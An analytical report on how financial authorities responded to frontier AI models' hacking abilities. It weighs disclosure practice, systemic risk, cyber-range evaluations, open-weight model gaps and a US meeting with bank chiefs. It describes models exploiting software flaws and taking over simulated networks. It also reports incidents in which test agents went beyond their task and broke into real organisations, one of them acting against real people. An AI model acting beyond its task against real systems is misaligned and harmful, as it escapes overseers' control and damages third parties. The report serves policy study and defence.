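# How governments and financial regulators have responded to the cyber capabilities of frontier AI, and whether the responses are proportionate

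## How software flaws can threaten the financial system, and what authorities can do about them

Banks, payment networks and stock exchanges run on software, and all large software contains errors. An error that an attacker could use to break in or cause disruption is called a vulnerability. Most cyber attacks on financial firms have so far affected only one institution, which lost data or went offline for a while. But financial authorities have for years considered cyber attacks a possible cause of a wider crisis, because so many firms depend on the same programs and suppliers.

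On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, said that its new model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Within days, finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors began calling bank executives to private meetings. Later they sent letters, issued a formal warning and demanded written plans. Whether those reactions were proportionate depends partly on what the models can do and partly on conditions that predate them, such as how long software takes to repair and which powers the authorities hold.

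### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability can sit in a program for decades. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in firewalls, among other things, had one for 27 years. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets one computer tell another which parts of a message have arrived. The code checked the end of the reported range but not the start. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, that anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it by sending a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and the system tried to write to an invalid memory address. Mythos Preview found the flaw, Anthropic reported it, and OpenBSD's maintainers fixed it.

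Security researchers call a software flaw a zero-day when the software's maker does not know about it and so cannot have fixed it. A criminal or spy agency that finds one can keep it secret and build an exploit, a working technique for using the flaw. A researcher normally reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, and by custom gives them 90 days before publishing. The deadline is a compromise between keeping the flaw from attackers and making sure the maintainers don't put off the repair forever.

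Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, popularised this arrangement. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the maker issues a patch (a change to the software that removes the flaw) within 90 days, Google publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a patch on day 47 means publication on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Google publishes the details anyway, though a maker that is nearly ready can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the same 90-day and seven-day deadlines, but generally leaves 45 days between a patch and the full technical details, so that users have longer to install the patch.

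A patch protects a computer only once it is installed, and delays can occur before then. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes one that users rarely see, in which the maker of a component, such as a chip driver, has a fix ready but the companies that build the component into their products have not yet included it. Users then have to install the update, which banks do slowly for good reasons. A patch can break a payments system, so banks test patches first, as financial regulation requires. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, cites estimates that this cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.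 Banks therefore have to choose between patching quickly, at the risk of an outage, and leaving the flaw unpatched while they test properly.

Most organisations are slow to patch software flaws. CyberScoop reports, from the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, that the median time to patch a flaw completely had risen from 32 days to 43. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations, which had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber agency CISA lists as already under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. Exploiting vulnerabilities had also overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the report's 19 years. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the incidents in that edition date from November 2024 to October 2025, so both the slow patching and the shift towards exploiting vulnerabilities predate Mythos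 Preview.

A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes to attackers before banks have installed it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed, and work out what the flaw was. This used to take skilled people a good deal of time. The ESRB says that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, can "reportedly" get from a flaw to a working attack in significantly less than a day. If that is even roughly right, a capable attacker could have a working attack days before a bank that needs a week of testing installs the patch.

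The 90 days of silence may also be less useful than they were. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security researcher Himanshu Anand's view that the custom assumes the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw, which is no longer a safe assumption. The large number of incoming reports has led some maintainers of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) to a similar conclusion. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes one of them, Jeremy Stanley, who was "sorely tempted" to treat anything found with a language model as very easy for others to find, and to give up on secrecy.

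By its own count, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026, and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old and many had gone out without an independent check, so the ratio is not a failure rate. It does suggest that finding flaws has become much quicker than fixing them. Maintainers have released fixes for the 629, but the count doesn't show how many users have installed them.

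### How one flaw can become a systemic event

A break-in at a single bank mainly harms that bank. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some institutions, or at a supplier they share, disrupts the whole financial system. A software flaw can cause such disruption through a series of steps.

A software flaw can threaten the whole financial system because banks tend to run the same or similar operating systems, rent computing from the same few cloud companies and build on the same open-source components. One flaw in any of these gives attackers a way into many firms at once. Firms may not know that they share the flaw. The ESRB points out that the registers in which EU financial firms list their technology suppliers might miss dependencies further down the chain, including open-source code.

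Next, an important service has to stop. The sensitive ones are payment systems, clearing (working out who owes what to whom) and settlement (the final transfer of money or securities). Few institutions do this work, and others cannot easily stand in for them. If a clearing house goes down, a healthy bank may not receive money it was counting on that afternoon, and may then miss its own payments. How far the damage goes at this point depends on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep vital services running or restore them quickly.

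The last step is a loss of confidence. Customers who cannot reach their money, and cannot tell which banks have a problem, may move funds away from all the banks they suspect. Bank loans are repaid over years, but depositors can withdraw their money within an hour, so withdrawals can ruin a bank even after its computers are working again. The ESRB thinks repeated or simultaneous disruptions, even brief ones, could create this kind of doubt and cause money to move to places that seem safer, including other countries.

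Cyberattacks can also weaken the financial system slowly, even if no single attack is dramatic. If attacks become cheaper and more frequent, banks have to keep spending more on defence, which cuts their profits and leaves the sector weaker when an unrelated shock arrives.

The ESRB does not estimate how likely any of this is. Its three scenarios, which range from thefts at small banks to disruption of the whole system, are explicitly hypothetical. The CrowdStrike failure is a useful partial test because it hit a very large number of organisations through one shared supplier on one day, and no bank run followed. But it was an accident with a known cause and remedy. An attacker who was still inside the systems and wanted people to panic would be a harder case. The early steps of the route therefore have some precedent, but the step from a technical outage to mass withdrawals rests mostly on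 reasoning.

### The announcement of 7 April 2026 and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, and that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at this work. More than 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details, which they conceded made some of their claims hard to verify. For some flaws they published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a document, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic had the finding in April. The accuracy of the claims is disputed.

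Anthropic restricted access to the model to selected organisations, for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. Confidentiality agreements initially limited what partners could share, but Tech Brew reports that Anthropic later loosened them.

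The reasoning was that defenders needed a head start. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools had done. But they thought attackers might gain an advantage in the short run if developers released such models carelessly. The ESRB reached much the same view.

The head start lasted nine weeks from the first announcement, less than the customary 90 days for fixing a single software flaw. On 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general release with safeguards meant to block hacking. A less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic folded Glasswing into a wider programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

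### What the authorities can do

Financial authorities have a range of tools, from watching to punishing. The table puts them in rising order of force.

| Tool | What it means for a firm | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The authority collects incident reports and intelligence; the firm may notice little | All authorities |
| Private meeting | Executives hear a concern and answer questions | Finance ministry, central bank, supervisor |
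| Advisory | Public advice, which the firm may decline to follow | Cyber agency, supervisor |
| Supervisory letter | A written message on how to meet existing rules; it creates no new law | Supervisor |
| Required plan | The firm must set out what it will do and by when | Supervisor |
| Inspection or test | Examiners check systems and records, or specialists stage an attack | Supervisor, often the central bank |
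| Binding rule | A legal duty | Legislature, or a regulator within its powers |
| Sanction | A fine, limits on business or, at worst, loss of the licence | Supervisor, sometimes a court |

The order is only a rough guide to influence. A meeting obliges nobody to act, but it matters who calls it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that on the day of Anthropic's announcement, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gathered the heads of several of the largest American banks. Few bank chiefs would treat advice from those officials as optional. A supervisory letter likewise carries weight because the people who wrote it can later inspect the firm.

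The tools are divided among bodies with different jobs. A finance ministry can propose laws and speak for the government, but it seldom examines banks itself. A central bank protects financial stability, can lend in an emergency and often runs part of the payment system. In some countries it also supervises banks. A supervisor has the most direct authority over individual firms. Economists call the oversight of single firms microprudential and policy for the whole system macroprudential. A flaw in shared software is hard to assign to either, because each bank may be managing its own risk sensibly while all of them depend on the same component.

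Cyber agencies know the most about software flaws but generally have the least power over banks. CISA (2026) issued a directive on 10 June that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly. Inside Privacy notes that CISA could only encourage everyone else to take similar action.

Since long before Mythos, regulators have required banks to hold capital, a cushion of shareholders' money, against cyber attacks and other operational losses. According to Bloomberg, banks have sometimes resented this because such risks are harder to measure than bad loans. Capital helps a bank survive the cost of an attack, but it doesn't fix the software flaws that attackers exploit.

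All of these tools apply to banks, and very few financial authorities have any power over the companies that build the models. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that officials at the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings in April were worried about the lack of regulation of AI companies. It quotes Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, who did not think an adequate governance framework existed. The European Banking Authority is a partial exception, because it has gained the power to supervise key technology suppliers to EU banks. That power could reach an AI developer that banks come to rely on, but an attacker can use a model against a bank that has never bought anything from the model's developer. The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models wherever they are based, once they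 put a model on the EU market, but the European Commission, not a financial supervisor, has the power to designate models for extra obligations.

Officials also disagree about whether they should want such powers yet. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told reporters at the same meetings that rules made too early may miss their target or distort the technology, but that if regulators wait too long, things may already be out of control.

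### Two meanings of "proportionate"

When regulators call a rule "proportionate", they usually mean that it places a lighter burden on a small savings bank than on a global one. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in financial firms, firms apply the requirements with regard to their size, risk profile and complexity. The case for this rests partly on fixed costs. The ESRB observes that smaller banks do not pay proportionately less for defensive software, specialist staff and dealings with regulators, so poorly resourced institutions bear a disproportionate burden.

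The argument over the official reaction to Mythos is about whether the cost and force of a measure match the likelihood and size of the harm that the evidence supports. CISA's June directive shows what such a match can look like. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the directive's three-day deadline, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

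A measure can take account of a bank's size and still be a poor match for the risk. If regulators exempt small banks from a costly security requirement, they may leave the easiest targets open, and in the mildest of the ESRB's scenarios criminals go after smaller institutions first. An order that every large bank patch every flaw within three days would also spare small banks, but it would be out of proportion to the risk if most of those flaws were as minor as the ones at CISA's example agency, and the rush itself could cause outages.

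## What the models have been shown to do

The evidence on what frontier models can do to real systems varies in quality. Anthropic's statements about its own model are the weakest evidence, because the company chose what to publish and has a product to sell. Independent tests are better, although testers have to simplify the networks they attack. Flaws found in real software are more convincing, because a fix by the software's maintainers usually confirms that the flaw was real. Confirmed attacks by criminals or governments would be the most direct evidence of harm, but they are also the scarcest.

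### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

Anthropic wrote of thousands of zero-days in its launch announcement for Mythos. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, gave a larger figure the same day, "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500.

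The technical account by Carlini and colleagues gives outsiders more evidence to assess. Its most informative experiment tested whether models could turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The vulnerabilities were in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code inside web pages. Opus 4.6 had found them, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

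They also ran their models on about 1,000 open-source projects, from roughly 7,000 starting points, and graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 got past grade 2 only once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The searches were cheap. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen others. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

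They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by the next morning. For a financial supervisor this may be the most worrying claim, because it would mean that many more people could mount a serious attack. But it is an anecdote, with no count of how many engineers tried and failed.

Some of the flaws in the published examples did not lead to a working attack. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed in FFmpeg, a very widely used video program, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a working attack on it. The model also found a flaw in the kind of program that cloud companies use to keep customers separate on a shared machine. An attack on such a program would matter a great deal to banks that rent computing, but the model could not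 produce a working exploit.

Anthropic's examples involved operating systems, browsers and shared components, and it did not demonstrate an attack on a financial institution's own systems. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found it odd that Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws but identified only one by its number in the public catalogue.

### What outsiders confirmed and maintainers fixed

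Anthropic reported the first results from Project Glasswing on 22 May, saying that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Companies found most of these in their own code, and outsiders cannot check the total. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, counted 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla's result is firmer because it led to repairs in a finished product. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

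Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because the company publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, saved the reporting and patching figures from the day the dashboard opened.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
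| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

By November, security firms that Anthropic hired had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, about one in six, and judged 94% of them real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "real" generously, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic also lowered three of its totals in November after noticing that many reported findings were duplicates of one another.

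Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without this check, and some of those maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Thousands of flaws that the firms had confirmed had still not been written up, because Anthropic and its reviewers lacked the capacity.

The model has been less reliable at rating the severity of flaws than at finding real ones. In April, contractors who had checked 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and they agreed that 62% were high or critical. Around the start of September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared the model's ratings with the maintainers' and found that the model had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3% (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing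 Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

The samples differ, and maintainers may be inclined to play down flaws in their own work. A fair guess is that between half and two-thirds of the flaws the model classifies as serious really are. Even so, at the May rate of confirmation, Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the flaws it had already found in open-source code to be serious.

Garrity also objected that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws at the time, while its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made him doubt that the share of real findings was so high. Anthropic's glossary partly addresses that doubt, since the company also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and a new entry replaces it, but it doesn't explain the gap between 421 and 202.

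He also cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a common tool for transferring data. Of the five findings Stenberg received from Mythos Preview, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. One project is a small sample, but these results would give a maintainer a very different impression of the model than the 94% figure gives a reader.

In May Anthropic said that few patches were known because most reports were still within the customary 90 days for patching, its count probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down. The 90-day explanation has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, most of those flaws would still have lacked a known patch in November, unless a great many were duplicates.

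Companies have fixed their own code faster. Customers using Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A bank can therefore hope to fix its own programs fairly quickly, but it has to wait for maintainers, who may be volunteers, to fix shared open-source components.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The most detailed independent tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI tests attacks safely on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

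AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps of a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. However, it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test did not really measure its ability to attack industrial equipment.

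AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's inference that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A policy response aimed only at Anthropic would therefore have been out of date within weeks.

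Both ranges were easier to attack than a real network. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, the ranges had little defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In July, the ESRB cited the same test and described frontier models as reportedly able to carry out fully automated attacks on "complex systems". On the evidence then available, this was a stronger claim than AISI had made. A large bank has a security team watching its network, so the spring results are more relevant to a bank's smaller suppliers than to the bank itself.

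### How fast the models are improving

AISI also measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. It estimates how much time a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, runs the model on all of them, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time to estimate how long the figure takes to double.

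The estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. This raises the growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

These estimates are rough. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure the model's limit. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others. To keep results comparable with earlier years, it also set a low cap on how much text a model could process, which makes recent models look weaker than they are.

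The doubling time seems fairly robust. If any single model is left out, the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also gets 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work. The trend's implications for a bank are harder to judge, because the tasks are self-contained puzzles and AISI says they cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

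### GPT-6 Astra and the hardened network

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI was judging its own product, as Anthropic was when it made its claims in April, but outsiders have given GPT-6 Astra harder tests than they had given Mythos Preview at its launch.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on them, Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used open-source database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but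 Irregular had switched off one of its main protections, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw.

The model solved none of the challenges that Irregular had classed as hardest, and it failed against fully hardened targets (systems configured throughout to resist attack). It also barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion, succeeding in 52% of those tasks compared with 51%. For a bank that relies on detecting intruders, this result would matter at least as much as the rise from 34 to 86.

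AISI published its own hardest test on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the test, a simulated company with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. A US security company helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

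According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its first or fastest run. AISI had spent five months building the range. It also observed the models doing original security research, in which they formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them. It had not seen this on earlier ranges.

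AISI reasonably calls the results a floor for what the models can do, since it did not try larger budgets, better supporting software or a human expert guiding the model. But some of the test conditions helped the models. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let them reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also disabled one important Windows protection for technical reasons and switched off the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.

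Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, gives a roughly accurate account of the test's limits in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which tend to contain old systems that nobody has cleaned up. On the other hand, most real organisations use cloud services for logins and security, and the simulated company had none.

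### How far behind the open models are

Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict who uses their strongest models, monitor them and cut off abusers. These controls don't work on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on a private computer. Once such a model is public, its developer can't withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards. After a restricted model appears, defenders therefore have until the release of an open-weight model of similar ability to prepare.

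AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, on short hacking tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on simulated networks. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks to test on.

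Other evaluators reached compatible or more alarming results. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes two private evaluations that found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. These skills are narrower than taking over a network from start to finish, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

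AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on one of its ranges cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker may accept that because about seventy attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus 4.6.

If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open model as capable as April's Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warned against using the estimate to make this prediction, because GLM-5.2 matched models from before the April jump and nobody knew how quickly open developers could make the same jump. The estimate also leaves out Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the two governments examined separately in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

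### The case that Anthropic exaggerated

The best-known sceptic is the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and says the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also finds it "fishy" that almost none of the vulnerabilities in the data have a patch, and he objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

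The complaint about details was stronger in June, when he made it, than it is now. Anthropic has since published dozens of the flaws, including some in Linux, the database PostgreSQL and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Readers can check these flaws against the fingerprints Anthropic published earlier. But the published flaws are still a small part of the total, and Garrity's attempt to reconcile the numbers shows that publication alone hasn't resolved the complaint.

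The suspicion of commercial motives is reasonable, but it applies to almost everyone involved. Several Glasswing partners sell security products, and a frightening model is good for their business too. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with its developer. VulnCheck, which published the most careful criticism, sells a service for deciding which vulnerabilities matter. AISI has no model or security product to sell, which is one reason to give its results extra weight. Garrity himself calls AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding vulnerabilities.

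Schneier's claim about other models is partly right. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they are worse at exploiting them. The private tests of GLM-5.2 suggest the same. But Mozilla found far more flaws with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, which is evidence against his claim, although Mozilla may also have searched harder with Mythos Preview.

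The bigger gap seems to be in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In Anthropic's experiment, Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws but could almost never exploit them. Anthropic ran that experiment itself, but AISI's ranges, which also require a model to put many steps together, showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The change in April therefore looks smaller when judged only by models' ability to find flaws than when judged by their ability to exploit them.

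Schneier's argument shouldn't necessarily reassure a bank. If Mythos Preview is nothing special, Anthropic deserves less attention, but more people already have access to similar abilities, and restricting one model does little good. His argument weakens the case for panic over a single product, but the case for faster patching remains just as strong.

In April and May, the objection that AISI had tested undefended networks was decisive, and AISI raised it before its critics did. The December result answers part of it, because the newer network had real protections and no planted route, but there were still no people defending it. Nobody has publicly shown one of these models taking over a network while a competent security team tries to stop it, and Irregular's figures on evasion show no sign of rapid progress toward that.

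### Attacks outside the laboratory

The Jakarta Post reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from drafting a convincing email to running the whole break-in, so the label alone does not show whether the attackers needed a model. It also does not identify the model, which matters for judging whether the newest ones have changed anything.

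Accidents at the AI laboratories are in some ways better evidence, because the laboratories have records of what their models did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use tools and act by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that had not been properly sealed off.

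*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that in a small number of runs AISI's own agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its work around 1 October.

These intrusions are evidence that the models' abilities extend beyond simulations, since the models entered systems belonging to real organisations. Nobody intended the intrusions, so they are weak evidence of what criminals are doing.

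There is little public evidence about banks. The official concern does not rest on a known case of an AI-enabled attack disrupting a bank, and the ESRB acknowledged that data on real-world use of the models were limited. In the closest example from Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic did not say that the criminal had used AI.

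Such an attack could have happened without the public knowing. Banks generally report incidents to their supervisors in confidence, and investigators may be unable to tell from the traces whether an attacker had help from a model. Incident statistics can't yet show whether one has happened either. Verizon's 2026 study covers only incidents from before Mythos Preview, and it comes from a company rather than a public authority.

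### Claims and evidence

| Claim | Grade of evidence | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software | Developer's claim, partly confirmed in real software: outside firms judged 6,009 findings of all severities real, and maintainers patched 629 reported flaws | How many of the roughly 31,600 unreviewed findings are real and serious |
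| Models can turn flaws into working exploits on their own | Developer's claim for Mythos Preview; independent test on real software for GPT-6 Astra, done with OpenAI | Success against fully hardened targets |
| Models can take over a small, weakly defended network | Independent test (AISI, April and May 2026) | How often this would work in a real company, where the attacker must first get in |
| Models can take over a hardened network | Independent test (AISI, December 2026), with safeguards off and a setup error that helped the models | Success against an active security team, or a network that relies on cloud services |
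| The length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every few months | Independent test, with few long tasks | Whether the pace will last, and how far it carries over to real attacks |
| Open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months | Independent test of two open models | How long open models take to match the jump of April 2026 |
| Agents can get into real organisations' systems | Incidents disclosed by the laboratories | Whether they could do the same to a bank |
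| Attackers have used AI against governments | Attacks in the world, according to press reports | How much the AI contributed, and which models the attackers used |
| An AI-enabled attack could disrupt a bank or the wider financial system | Reasoning and hypothetical scenarios | A publicly confirmed case |

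## The United States: a private meeting with bank chiefs, then written guidance

US officials met privately with bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, before AISI had published its first test of the model. There is almost no public record of the meeting. Six weeks later, a New York state regulator issued written guidance to financial firms, and the federal bank supervisors issued their own documents over the summer and autumn.

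### The meeting of 7 April

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the chief executives of five large banks at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. According to Bloomberg, they were Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend. Regulators classify all these banks as systemically important, meaning they treat the banks' stability as a priority for the whole financial system.

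Officials arranged the meeting at short notice. However, most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings when the invitations went out, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Anthropic had also briefed senior US officials on the model before releasing it, though nobody has said how much warning this gave the government.

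Very little is public about what Bessent and Powell said. Anonymous sources told reporters the two men wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models, and to take precautions. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News that Friday and said Bessent "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. Neither Bloomberg nor Claims Journal reports any instruction or deadline.

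Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. Both accounts may be true, but Hassett's implies more government control over the release than anyone else has described.

The five executives at the meeting heard about the dangers of a tool that Project Glasswing already allowed JPMorganChase, their biggest competitor, to use to check its own code.

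The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that same week an appeals court declined to suspend the label while Anthropic challenged it. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the financial system as a whole, and that the meeting wasn't connected to the dispute. They reasoned that the Fed isn't a party to the dispute and that its examiners know banking operations well.

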